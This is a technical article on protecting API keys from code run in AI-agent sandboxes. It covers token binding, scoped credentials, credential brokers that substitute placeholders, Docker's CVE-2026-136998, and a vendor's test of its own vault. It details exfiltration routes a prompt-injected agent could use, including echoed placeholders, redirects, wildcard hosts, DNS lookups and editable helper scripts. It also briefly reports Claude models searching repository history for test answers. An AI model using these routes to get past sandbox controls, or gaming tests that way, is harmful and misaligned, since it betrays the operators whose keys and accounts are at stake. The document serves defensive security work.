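Mutual TLS also protects the query and the body, because the proof applies to the whole connection. It is harder to set up, since the API has to ask for a certificate before it can see the token. It also conflicts with proxies that decrypt the sandbox's traffic, like the one in Anthropic's Managed Agents. Such a proxy would need the private key, because it opens its own connection to the API.

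### When generated code is the holder

Both methods protect a stolen token only if the thief doesn't also have the private key. If the harness puts both in the sandbox, the invoice script can copy them and send them out. The thief can then sign valid proofs from anywhere, so holder binding doesn't protect against the script. It still helps with accidental leaks that expose only the token, such as a printed request header.

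The harness can instead keep the private key in a separate process or a hardware chip that signs on request but never releases the key, so the script cannot copy it. But Fett and colleagues warn that hostile code can request new proofs as long as the program it has infected is online. It can also send those proofs to an attacker's machine, which can use them with a copy of the token.

SSH, a standard tool for logging in to remote machines, has long had the same limitation. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a background program that holds a user's private keys. According to Smallstep's *SSH Agent Explained*, it keeps the keys in memory, does not let anyone export them, and uses them only to sign. With agent forwarding, programs on a remote machine can request signatures from the user's SSH agent. IETF's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* describes this as letting remote systems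 use the keys without exposing them, and GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* compares it to asking a friend to type their password for you.

Suppose the finance team forwards an SSH agent into the sandbox so that the invoice script can push its summary to the repository. The script cannot copy the repository key, but it can request a signature whenever it needs to log in. The agent normally signs without asking the user, and it offers every key it holds. If one of those keys opens the company's servers, the script can log in there too. The team would do better to forward a separate agent that holds only the repository key.

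Closing the sandbox normally ends the script's access to the signer, but the script may already have collected proofs to use later. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs dated in the future on a bank computer and takes them to another machine. If the invoice script chooses the time in each proof, it could similarly request one for every minute of the next hour and send them out with the token. An API that requires fresh nonces would reject these proofs, because the script cannot predict the nonces. If the API does not use nonces, the signer rather than the script can set the time. Without either protection, the proofs work until the token expires.

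The script might also bypass the signer. If it can request tokens from the authorization server, it can create its own key pair, request a token tied to that pair, and send the token and private key to an attacker. The harness therefore has to request tokens from outside the sandbox as well as protect the signer's key.

### Two narrow credentials in use

OpenAI limits scope for customers who run agents in their own sandboxes. A program called the executor connects each sandbox to OpenAI's service, and OpenAI requires a separate executor for each session. The executor needs a credential called an environment key. In documentation from Runloop, which rents out sandboxes, the customer passes this key as the environment variable CODEX_API_KEY.

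Generated code can read the environment key, but OpenAI notes that it can use the key only to connect environments. The customer's application keeps a separate key outside the sandbox for starting sessions, running models and managing vaults. An invoice script that copied the environment key could not use it to run models at the customer's expense or change the vault's contents.

Even a key that can only connect an environment needs protection. Someone who stole it and also learned a session's environment ID might be able to connect their own machine and receive commands meant for the sandbox. This is a guess based on the key's purpose, not a reported attack.

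Claude Cowork similarly gives its virtual machine a session token with fewer permissions instead of the user's own credentials. Anthropic can revoke this token separately from the user's own, so it can stop a suspicious session without logging the user out.

The proxy that Anthropic added after the file theft checks for this token, but it cannot stop an attacker from using a copy elsewhere. Anthropic's servers cannot identify which requests come from Cowork, so a copy would presumably work until it expired or Anthropic revoked it.

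### A proposed authenticator for agents

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, combines scope, audience and holder binding. It is modelled on passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. The user's phone or computer holds a separate private key for each site, and the browser checks which site the user is on, so a fake site cannot obtain a login for the real one.

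In the proposal, a process outside the agent's sandbox or user account holds a separate private key for each agent and service, in secure hardware where possible. The harness reads the service's identity from the live connection, so the model cannot choose it. If a prompt injection sent the agent to an attacker's server, the process would have no key for that server.

A person sets the agent's permissions by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the allowed services and actions, an expiry time, and any actions that need fresh approval. For the invoice task, Dana's mandate might allow reading invoices at the billing API and writing to one repository. The authenticator checks each access request against the mandate before signing. The service then does its own check of the signature and mandate, and uses DPoP to issue a short-lived token that works only with the agent's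 key. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second mandate can only be narrower.

Ganesan has not built a full version, measured its performance or tested it with users. Ganesan argues informally that the design is secure and plans a formal proof. For five real incidents, Ganesan predicts that the design would have blocked three and contained two, but these predictions are untested. Many of the parts, including passkeys and DPoP, already exist, which makes the proposal more plausible but doesn't show that the combination works.

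The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched and their descendants. The paper notes that most desktop operating systems cannot reliably prove which process made a request, and that someone with administrator access can defeat the check.

Even a perfect check would not exclude the invoice script, because the agent launches it, making it one of those descendants. Ganesan treats everything the agent starts as untrusted and relies on the mandate to limit the damage. If Dana's mandate allows reading all invoices, the script can get access to all of them.

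### The dispute over narrow scopes

Anthropic's engineers doubt that such limits are enough, so they moved their service's tokens out of the sandbox. They object that narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token".

The objection has merit because a scope lists permitted actions, not everything a program can achieve with them. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Read access to the repository would have looked harmless to someone who had forgotten that its history contained the answers. Anthropic also finds that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions in ways nobody anticipated, so a scope that is safe with one model may be unsafe with a more capable one.

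But moving a token out of the sandbox does not narrow its powers. If generated code can still have requests sent with the token, it can use every permission the token has, so a broad token leaves more that could go wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, address this problem by putting a gateway in front of the application. The gateway refuses anything that an agent's scopes and policies do not explicitly allow. They assume both that credentials may leak and that the model may not be trustworthy.

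The token should be kept outside the sandbox and also have narrow permissions. Keeping it outside prevents the script from copying it for use elsewhere, which narrow permissions can't do. The permissions still matter because they limit what the script can do during the run, wherever the token is kept. Anthropic's advice elsewhere supports using both measures, saying that an agent with read-only access to a database can be used far more widely than one that can change live data. OpenAI also recommends both, with a broker outside the sandbox adding narrowly scoped credentials to approved requests.

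If a prompt injection caused the finance team's script to request a refund, an unrestricted billing key in the broker could let the refund go through, even though the script never saw the key. The billing API would reject the request if the key were read-only.

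## Letting a program use a key it never holds

A service may check for an API key, but the program calling it doesn't have to be the one that supplies the key. In brokered use, code in the sandbox sends a request without the real key, and a credential broker outside the sandbox adds the key before the request reaches the service. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, argues that an agent needs the ability to call an API but rarely needs the credential itself.

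Vendors often call this "injecting" the key, and they use the same word for putting a key in an environment variable. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that a key in a variable can be useful to an attacker long after the sandbox stops. With a broker, the script can use the key only while the broker keeps adding it.

### One request through a broker

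The invoice script calls the billing API over HTTPS, so its requests are encrypted. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that a proxy that only relays an encrypted connection cannot add a key, because it cannot read the request. The broker therefore has to end the script's encrypted connection itself, add the key, and send the request to the billing API over a second encrypted connection.

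For this to work, the script has to accept the broker as the billing API. A program normally checks that a certificate authority it trusts has signed the server's certificate. The operator therefore adds the broker's own certificate authority to the sandbox's trusted list, so the broker can make a certificate for the billing API that the script will accept. Attackers use the same technique in man-in-the-middle attacks, and Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes Docker's proxy as "man-in-the-middle by design".

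Suppose the billing API is at `api.billing.example`. The Monday request goes as follows:

1. The operator gives the broker the real billing key and a rule that allows it to go only to `api.billing.example`. The sandbox starts with BILLING_KEY set to a placeholder.
2. The script asks for last week's invoices and puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header, as it would a real key.
3. The connection goes to the broker, which presents its own certificate for `api.billing.example`. The script accepts it and sends the request, and the broker decrypts it.
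4. The broker checks the destination against its rule.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the billing key.
6. The broker opens a new encrypted connection to the real billing API and sends the request.
7. The API returns the invoices, and the broker passes them to the script.

Only one line of the request changes:

```text
From the script to the broker
GET /invoices?from=2026-11-30&to=2026-12-06
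Host: api.billing.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a91

From the broker to the billing API
GET /invoices?from=2026-11-30&to=2026-12-06
Host: api.billing.example
Authorization: Bearer <the real billing key>
```

Some brokers add the `Authorization` header themselves, so the script can leave it out. A placeholder key is still useful because many programs won't start without a key. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes how agents on Google's Gemini service set a dummy token to pass the local login check in GitHub's command-line program. The broker then replaces it with the real token.

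The connection can reach the broker in two ways. Variables such as HTTPS_PROXY can direct a program's traffic to a proxy, but programs can ignore them. Anthropic notes that `fetch()`, the standard function for web requests in Node.js, ignores them by default. Vercel and LangChain instead redirect the traffic at the network level, whatever the program's settings. Docker has both kinds of proxy, but according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, only the kind that programs must be configured to use adds credentials. A script that ignored the proxy settings might still reach the billing API, but without the key.

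Many brokers check only the host name of a request, but Tuttle describes rules at Vercel that can also match the request's path, type, query and headers. The finance team could use such a rule to add the billing key only when the script reads invoices.

The broker must check the real API's certificate when it opens the second connection, because the script receives only the broker's certificate and cannot detect whether the broker has connected to an impostor. Brokers generally don't add keys to unencrypted requests. *Secrets*, documentation from the sandbox provider Daytona, explains that doing so would send the key across the network in readable form.

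Whoever has the private key of the broker's certificate authority can impersonate any website to a sandbox that trusts that authority. Vercel and the network company Cloudflare (2026) limit this risk by creating a separate authority for each sandbox. Gondolin, sandbox software from Earendil Works, stores its authority in a folder on the host, and an operator who wants a new authority for each run has to choose a temporary folder.

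Brokering also reduces privacy, since the broker can read everything in a connection it decrypts, including the invoices. Vercel decrypts a connection only if the customer has set up a rule for that host that requires it. Anthropic's Managed Agents decrypt all outbound traffic, so a company that uses them has to trust Anthropic with the contents as well as the key.

### Placeholders, overwritten headers and tool proxies

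With placeholder replacement, the broker searches each request for a known placeholder and replaces it with the real secret. Deno's *Security* describes this design in the company's Deno Sandbox. The customer lists the approved hosts for each secret. A program that prints the secret's variable sees only a long random string beginning with `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`, which Deno says is useless to an attacker's server.

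The list of hosts for a secret does not limit where other data can go. Deno's sandboxes can contact any host by default, so the invoice script could send the invoices anywhere, even though it could not send out the billing key. The customer has to set a separate egress allowlist to prevent that.

Daytona replaces a placeholder only if it is in a request header and the script has not altered it. It makes an exception for Basic authentication, a login method that combines a username and password and encodes them in Base64. The broker decodes the pair, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again. Earendil Works' *Secrets Handling* describes the same exception in Gondolin.

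If the script sends a placeholder to an unapproved host, Daytona forwards it unchanged, while Gondolin blocks the whole request. Neither reveals the key, but blocking also keeps the invoices in the same request inside the sandbox.

In Docker's main design, a broker has a list of services, each with its own domains and header. When a request goes to one of those domains, the broker writes the correct key into the header, replacing whatever the script put there. The sandbox usually contains only the fixed text `proxy-managed` in place of the key, and the broker does not need to find that text in the request.

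Overwriting the header would help against the trick used on Claude Cowork, in which an attacker's instructions supplied the attacker's own API key. The broker would replace that key with the customer's, so the upload should arrive in the customer's own account. A broker that only replaces placeholders would leave the attacker's key unchanged. Overwriting fails to protect the customer if the service also accepts a key elsewhere in the request, such as in another header.

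The drawback is that the broker, not the script, chooses the key. A script that needs two accounts at the same service would get the same key for both. The built-in rules may also miss a related domain. Docker says its GitHub service does not cover `npm.pkg.github.com`, where GitHub hosts private packages, and tells customers to set up a "custom secret" for it. Custom secrets use placeholders, so Docker supports both designs.

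Brokers that write headers also need a rule for when they cannot get the secret. E2B sends the request without the header, even if the script had supplied one. Loganathan describes a stricter rule at LangChain, where the broker rejects the request if it fails to fetch the credential from the customer's server. Both rules protect the key, but under E2B's rule the script gets an ordinary login error from the billing API. A model might then rewrite a correct script several times when the real fault is a misspelled secret name in the broker's settings.

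Anthropic's Managed Agents also have a tool proxy for services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For the invoice task, the model would call a tool such as "list invoices" and give the dates. The proxy receives the call with a token that identifies the session, uses it to find the right credential in the vault, and then contacts the service. According to Anthropic, even the harness never receives the credential.

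A tool proxy makes the authenticated request itself, so it does not have to decrypt the sandbox's traffic. It also offers only the operations someone built into the tool. But because the model makes the calls, a generated script cannot call the billing API in a loop and add up the results. The invoices come back through the model's context, which is awkward if there are thousands of them.

Anthropic later added placeholders too. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes them as a way for command-line programs in the sandbox to log in to services. Pluto Security had earlier found that agents could read environment variables. This is still true of ordinary variables, but a variable from the vault now contains only a placeholder.

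| System | What the sandbox sees | What the broker changes | At an unapproved host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deno Sandbox | A random placeholder | The placeholder in an outgoing request | The host gets at most the placeholder; an egress allowlist can block the request |
| Daytona | A random placeholder | Headers | The host gets the placeholder |
| Gondolin | A random placeholder | Headers, and the query if the operator allows it | The broker blocks the request |
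| Docker, by service | The text `proxy-managed` | The service's login header | The network policy blocks the request, or lets it through without the key |
| Managed Agents, vault variables | A placeholder | Headers, the body or both | The host gets the placeholder, if the network settings allow the request |
| Managed Agents, tool proxy | No key or placeholder | Nothing, as the proxy makes its own request | With no matching credential, the proxy connects without logging in |

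### Where brokers fit badly

Brokers work best when a program copies its key into a header unchanged. Some services, such as AWS, never receive the secret key and instead require the program to use it to calculate a signature for each request. A program that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and the broker can't fix the request by replacing text because the secret doesn't appear in it. The broker would have to calculate a new signature with the real key, which requires code written for that signing method. Anthropic warns that its vault variables do not work with this method.

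Databases cause a similar problem because programs usually connect to them with a specialised protocol instead of HTTPS, so a broker for web requests has no header to rewrite. A program connecting to PostgreSQL normally uses the password to answer a mathematical challenge instead of sending it. Daytona gives a database password as an example of a secret it can protect, but its rules limit this to databases that accept the password in an HTTPS header.

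Gondolin can forward a database connection without changing it, but the script then needs the real password. Earendil Works' *Gondolin Security Design* recommends short-lived credentials with few permissions for these connections. Docker forwards the user's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, so any program there can request signatures.

Certificate pinning blocks the broker at an earlier step. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes pinning as building an application to accept only a particular public key. Such an application rejects the broker's certificate even if the rest of the sandbox trusts it. The documentation for devsandbox, another sandbox tool, lists some cloud providers' software libraries among the programs affected. Programs without pinning can still fail if they keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so devsandbox sets five variables to tell Node.js, Python,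 Git and other tools about its certificate.

A program that checks the format of its key at startup may also reject the placeholder. Docker lets customers choose the placeholder for a custom secret, so they can make it look like a real key.

Exchanging one secret for another is riskier because it can put a real credential in the sandbox. When a script sends a placeholder to a login service, the broker replaces it with the real password. The service then returns an access token, which Anthropic's broker passes to the script unchanged. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker's broker can handle some logins on the host and give the sandbox a stand-in for the token, but the `passthrough` setting turns this off.

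Some services expect the key in the query part of the web address or in the body of the request. Gondolin replaces placeholders in the query only if the operator turns this on, because a service is more likely to repeat a web address in its response. Replacing them in the body is even more dangerous. If the broker did this for the repository host and the script included the repository key's placeholder in its summary, the broker would write the real key into the summary, where everyone with access to the repository could read it.

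Anthropic replaces placeholders in both request headers and bodies unless the customer limits replacement to one of them, and it recommends using only headers where possible. According to an earlier version of the documentation, Docker's broker replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request. It now replaces the placeholder only in specified headers, which is safer but excludes services that accept a key only in the body.

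### Why the script cannot leak the key

Brokered use prevents leaks by never giving the script the key. The argument has three premises:

1. The key's real value never enters the sandbox by any route.
2. The broker sends the value only to the right destination.
3. The broker itself is sound.

If all three are true, code in the sandbox cannot learn the key, so it cannot print it, encode it or hide it in the order of a customer list. This holds even if the model follows an injected prompt or a scanner fails to recognise the key. However, this protects only the key's value, and the script can still make any request that the broker will authenticate.

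A placeholder in BILLING_KEY is not enough to keep the real key out of the sandbox. If the team also keeps the key in a settings file and shares the folder containing it with the sandbox, the script can read the key there. Docker's clone mode, which protects a developer's repository from changes, still lets the agent read the whole folder, including `.env` files that Git ignores. Docker warns customers to store secrets elsewhere.

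The key can also come back in a response, for example if the billing API repeats the request's headers in an error message. Daytona replaces the real key with the placeholder in responses, and claims that code in the sandbox can therefore never read the key. That claim is too strong, because a service could return the key in a form the broker does not recognise. Docker has a similar filter for custom secrets that recognises the original key and three common encodings, but Docker acknowledges that the filter could miss a key split across separate fields.

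The key should go only to a service that uses it to check the request and does not give it to anyone else. A list of allowed host names only approximates this rule. Daytona lets customers create a secret without such a list, and the broker will then send the key to any host, including one the script's author controls. A user with permission to manage Daytona's secrets can also change the list, without knowing the key, so that the broker sends the key to a new host.

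Redirects make the destination harder to control, because an approved server can send a program to another address. Gondolin follows redirects itself, outside the sandbox, and checks each new address against its rules. It also checks the IP address behind the host name, so that an approved name cannot lead to a private machine on the company's network.

The broker must be secure because it holds the real keys and processes requests from code that may be hostile. Earendil Works says Gondolin relies on the host machine and on QEMU, the software that runs its virtual machines. If code escapes from the virtual machine to the host, keeping the key on the host no longer protects it. Operators can also expose a key by accident. In Gondolin, the operator's own code for inspecting requests may run after the broker adds the key, so a line that logs the headers could write the real key to disk.

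### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested these protections in Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product, on 27 September 2026. Generated code names a "connector", a stored record that links a credential to one service, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service. They ran their tests as a program inside the company's Python sandbox, without special access to the vault, and set the expected result of each test before running it.

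They ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub. The researchers looked for the credentials inside the sandbox. They then checked where the vault would send the credentials by using echo services, which are websites that return a copy of any request they receive.

| | FRED experiment | GitHub experiment |
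|---|---|---|
| Search inside the sandbox | Environment variables, the process's environment file, 12 common credential locations and folders for mounted secrets | Environment variables and the headers of a request prepared by the program |
| Request to the connector's own service | Failed with an error about a missing key | Succeeded and returned the account's identity |
| Requests elsewhere | Three echo services, two unrelated APIs and the metadata services of Amazon and Google | Two echo services and one unrelated API |
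| Credentials found | None | None |

The successful GitHub request was the positive control, which showed that the vault could log in to GitHub without giving the program a token. The echo services and unrelated APIs were negative controls, which were not supposed to receive a credential. Both kinds are necessary because a sandbox with no network connection would also send no credentials to those services.

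The researchers counted 16 probes in seven areas, and all 16 gave the expected result. Five tested whether the vault tied the credential to its own host. Two each covered the process environment, the filesystem, disclosure to other sites, the program's ability to observe the credential, and cloud metadata. The last checked that an authorised connector worked.

The sandbox had 20 environment variables, none with a suspicious name or a recognisable credential. None of the 12 file locations existed. The echo services received no `Authorization` header from the vault, and OpenAI's API returned missing-authentication errors in both experiments. Requests to the two metadata services timed out after six seconds.

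The FRED connector did not work because its settings made the vault put the key in the `Authorization` header, while FRED requires it in the query. The researchers scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they were secure, so this failure did not count against the 16 security results. That is reasonable, since the mistake revealed no key, but a perfect security score does not mean that every connector is usable.

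The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a security test. Without a successful request, the experiment does not show that the vault was adding the FRED key to anything. The echo services would have received no key whether the vault was withholding it from them or not adding it to any request. The evidence that the vault sends a credential only to the service it belongs to therefore comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which tried only three other sites.

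The search inside the sandbox had a similar weakness. It looked for suspicious variable names and for the fixed opening characters of common tokens. GitHub's tokens have a fixed opening, but a FRED key is 32 lower-case letters and digits with no fixed opening, so the search could have missed one stored in a variable with a name that didn't look suspicious.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 hand-picked probes cannot show how often the vault would fail. They did not repeat the tests to check for variation or send many requests at once. Nor did they test redirects, attempts to capture a renewed login token, or an approved service that had become hostile. These omissions matter because an attacker would look for unusual cases, while the tests cover ordinary requests to well-behaved sites.

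The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score for theft of a key through another website fell from 20 to 4, while the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the difference is plausible because a vault does not change what a key permits.

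Outside researchers at Pluto Security examined Anthropic's Managed Agents. They removed the sandbox's proxy settings, tried to connect directly to outside addresses and requested cloud metadata, and every attempt failed. They also found that the agent could not read the vault's secrets, but this finding concerns credentials for the tool proxy, so it provides little evidence about the newer placeholders.

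Echo services can mislead teams that want to test their own broker. Daytona warns that its broker removes the real key from every response, so an echo service always appears to have received the placeholder. The same filter could hide a key sent to the wrong site. Corvic's result is somewhat stronger because the echoed requests had no `Authorization` header, and a filter that masks only the key would normally leave the header's name. A more reliable test is to store a disposable key, send requests to an unapproved server that the team controls, and read that server's log.

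## How credential brokers fail

Developers and security researchers have found that each part of a broker's protection can fail. The real key can get into the sandbox, the broker can send the key to the wrong service, and the broker itself can be faulty.

### When an approved service returns the key

A broker that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request can leak the real key if an approved service repeats part of that request. Several developers asked about this case when discussing Deno Sandbox online. For example, a script could create a customer whose name is the placeholder. The broker would replace the name with the key before sending the request, and the service would return the key when the script read the customer's record back. The service would be working correctly, since it has no way to distinguish the key from an ordinary name.

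The finance team's billing key is read-only, so the billing API would refuse to create the customer. But a search could still leak the key. A search for an unknown customer may return an error that repeats the search text, and if the script searched for the placeholder, the error would contain the real key.

The model provider can also repeat the key. Coding agents such as Claude Code often run inside the sandbox and send the conversation to the provider through the broker. If a command prints the placeholder for the provider's key, the placeholder becomes part of the conversation. A broker that replaces placeholders in request bodies would then write the real key into the next message to the model, and the model could repeat it.

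Replacing placeholders only in headers would prevent all three leaks. The table compares Earendil Works' default for Gondolin with the looser rule in Docker's earlier guide and the current rule in *sbx secret set-custom*, Docker's reference page for the command that creates custom secrets.

| Where the broker replaces a placeholder | Gondolin | Docker custom secrets, earlier guide | Docker custom secrets, command reference |
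|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Query | Only if the operator turns it on | Yes | No |
| Path of the web address | No | Yes | No |
| Body | No | Yes | No |

Under Docker's earlier default, a script could get the key from any page on an approved host that repeated its input. With Gondolin, the page has to repeat a header, which is rarer, but a script that finds such a page still gets the key because Gondolin does not alter responses.

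It is safer still if the broker replaces the placeholder only in a particular header. Otherwise the script could put the placeholder in `User-Agent`, the header that identifies the calling program, and the broker would insert the real key there. Some services display that header in a list of recent activity, which could expose the key. dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, part of the documentation for an agent system, describes a broker that has a list of permitted headers for each secret and rejects the whole request if the placeholder appears anywhere else.

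Many brokers, like Daytona's, also scrub the real key from responses. A scrub reliably catches only exact copies, although dvergr's documentation calls a single scrub at the broker "complete". Varlock, a secrets tool with a similar broker, acknowledges that its filter misses copies that the service has escaped, re-encoded or cut short. For example, if the billing API showed only the first 20 characters of a search, a filter looking for the whole key would let those 20 characters through. Novita, a sandbox provider, promises only that its broker "attempts" to replace the key in supported formats.

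Scrubbing the key from responses at the broker still works better than scanning the output of a program that holds the key. Such a program can disguise the key in any way before printing it, whereas a script behind a broker can get a disguised key only if a service alters the key and returns it. Varlock advises customers to use a secret only with hosts they trust not to return it.

Rules that match a request's path, like Vercel's, reduce the number of pages an operator has to trust. If the broker adds the billing key only to requests for `/invoices`, a search page elsewhere on the same host never receives it. fnox, another secrets tool, can combine a path rule with a limit to one header. Path rules need care because the same path can sometimes be written in several ways. In version 0.53.0 of its sandbox software, Docker (2026) made path matching in its network rules case-insensitive and told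 customers to review any rule that depended on case.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that doesn't accept free-form requests. The agent asks for a permitted action, and the broker makes a request that fits a fixed schema. This leaves a script few places to put a placeholder, but someone has to write a schema for each service. The researchers have built a prototype and planned an evaluation covering prompt injection and tool misuse. They describe keeping the secret hidden as a conditional goal, a more careful claim than most vendors make.

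### A list of hosts that Docker never checked

The most serious known failure of a broker's destination rules is CVE-2026-136998, a publicly disclosed flaw in Docker's sandbox product. Which hosts receive a key depends on the kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. Anyone can publish a kit, so version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, began asking developers for approval before a third-party kit could use a stored key. Docker saved each approval with the service's name and the hosts the developer had agreed to.

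The broker never read the list of hosts. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at a security company, reported the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. When a request left the sandbox, the broker checked only that the developer had approved the service. It then sent the key to whatever hosts the current version of the kit named. The missing check was the last line here:

```text
Before version 0.55.0
  Has the developer approved this service?

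From version 0.55.0
  Has the developer approved this service?
  Did the developer approve this host for it?
```

A kit's publisher could win approval with a legitimate version and later release an update that named the publisher's own server. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a test server. After the kit changed, Docker did not ask for approval again, and the server received the dummy key. The approval remained in place even after the sandbox was deleted.

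An egress allowlist would not have helped, because the changed kit could also add its server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt. The log recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the broker had added a key to it.

*Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) lists 13 built-in services affected by the flaw: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only Anthropic, but all 13 use the same code to add keys. If the finance team had run its agent from a third-party kit with GitHub access, an update could have sent the repository key to a stranger.

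Faisal adds that the approval applied to a service, not to a particular kit or version, so an approval meant for one kit may have covered another. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's description, in which an attacker's kit could "reuse an existing service binding" (a saved approval).

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The broker now enforces the approved hosts separately for API keys and OAuth logins, according to *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also treats an approval that lists no hosts as missing. Third-party kits in an older format may still be a gap because, according to Docker's guide, they can use their credentials without a saved approval.

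Endor Labs scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and Docker scored it 5.6, but they used different versions of CVSS, the standard severity scale. Kennedy first gave it 9.3, then lowered the score because an attacker cannot reach the flaw over the network and needs the developer to fetch the malicious kit. On the newer version, which Docker used, Kennedy's score is 6.9.

The remaining difference is whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Docker's score includes no harm beyond its own software. Kennedy's approach seems more useful to a team deciding how quickly to upgrade, because a thief does the damage at the provider, by running up charges or reading private code.

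The Hacker News reported no known attacks, but this is limited reassurance because the log did not show which connections carried a key. Developers could still search the log for unfamiliar hosts. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to upgrade, review their existing approvals and replace their keys if they find anything suspicious, since upgrading alone does not cancel a stolen key.

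### Redirects and wildcards

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, published an advisory about a similar flaw in a command-line program from Coder, which provides development environments. The program replaced a placeholder in a web address with the user's real session token without checking which host the address belonged to.

A program can also check the wrong address. GCVE's *GHSA-9857-6mw7-fq2m* describes this failure in gitoxide, a library for working with Git repositories. A server could redirect the library to an unencrypted address on another machine. Before sending the user's password, the library checked the original address, which was encrypted, instead of the new one, so it sent the password to the new machine in readable form. A broker that follows redirects has to check every new address, as Gondolin does. dvergr lists this check among the improvements still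 to make.

Wildcards weaken a destination check even when the check works correctly. In Docker's custom secrets, `*.billing.example` covers every name one level below `billing.example`, and `**.billing.example` covers names at any depth. Both patterns also approve hosts that do not exist yet. If the billing company lets customers choose their own subdomains, an attacker could register one and receive the key. In Gondolin, a wildcard also lets the sandbox send other data to any matching host, because Gondolin adds each secret's hosts to the sandbox's general allowlist. Docker accepts only exact names for custom secrets in its cloud sandboxes, which is a better rule for most keys.

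Daytona allows secrets with no list of hosts, and these are even riskier. On 3 November 2026, in version 0.51.0, Docker stopped replacing placeholders for custom secrets without hosts.

An attempt to send a placeholder to the wrong host can also be a warning. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* describes a broker that can let the placeholder through, block the request or shut down the sandbox. Letting it through makes sense when a program uploads a session log that happens to contain the placeholder. Shutting down makes sense if an install script tries to send a publishing token to an unknown host during a release build, because the team can no longer trust the resulting software.

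### Logins that put the real token in the sandbox

A broker protects only the credentials it manages. A Docker kit can use the `passthrough` setting, which lets an OAuth login put the real token in the sandbox. A developer who uses someone else's kit has to read its configuration to find out whether it uses this setting.

A developer can also put a real token in the sandbox by accident. For some built-in agents, including Claude Code and Codex, Docker handles OAuth logins on the host, which keeps the real tokens out of the sandbox. According to Docker's guide, this protection does not extend to third-party kits, even those that build on a built-in agent and copy its login settings. If a developer adds tools to the Claude Code kit and logs in from inside the sandbox, the login works, but the real token is stored in the sandbox, where generated code can read it. Docker recommends using a stored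 API key instead if the service offers one.

Once a sandbox contains a real token, its network restrictions are the main remaining defence, and they can have gaps. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a gap in Docker's egress allowlist, which covered web requests but not DNS, the system that turns host names into network addresses. A program could put part of a token into a host name and look it up, and whoever ran the name server for that domain would receive it. This flaw matters much less if the sandbox holds only a placeholder for the token.

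### A helper script that the agent can edit

The host side of the broker can also be vulnerable. Docker's broker can obtain a key by running a command on the host, such as a script that fetches it from a password manager. If that script is in a project folder shared with the sandbox, generated code may be able to change it. The broker would later run the changed script on the host, outside the sandbox, where the script could read the key and much else.

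Docker warns customers to keep the helper, and any files it loads, out of folders that a sandbox can write to. Docker now runs the helper from an empty temporary directory, so a relative name such as `./helper` no longer resolves to a file in the project. But it does not check where a helper specified by its full path is stored, or restrict what the helper can do.

### One broker or many scattered keys

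A broker gathers keys that would otherwise be spread across many programs, so one fault can expose several. By default, Docker makes stored secrets available to every sandbox on the machine. A kit that exploited the missing host check would have obtained the key that all the others used.

Sandbox flaws add to the risk by exposing the machine that holds the keys. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* reported that Docker had fixed a flaw that let sandboxed code read and change files on a Mac outside its shared folder. Faisal describes another flaw, in Docker's command for copying files, that could expose cloud credentials and SSH keys. The operating system's keychain, if the host has one, offers some protection against such flaws because the ability to read files is not enough to open it.

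Scattered keys are also hard to protect, because nobody knows where they all are. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for Model Context Protocol servers, of which 2,117 were valid. The healthcare company that Maiti studied had 12 keys in a single startup file. Maiti's new design gives each agent its own broker, a small separate process called a sidecar, which also limits the number and size of the agent's requests.

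Storing keys in many places limits what a thief gets from any one of them, but not by much if each place holds a dozen. A broker is also easier to repair. One Docker release corrected the check for all 13 services, while the healthcare company had to clean up its machines separately. On balance a broker is safer, especially if it holds only the keys its own agent needs. Sidecars do this, and Docker's customers can do something similar by limiting a secret to one sandbox. A broker that serves several sandboxes has to identify which one sent each request, or one agent could use another's keys.

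### Tests from inside a sandbox

An operator can test for many of these failures with two web servers they control and a disposable key for a real service. The broker's rules should allow the key to go to the real service and to one of the servers.

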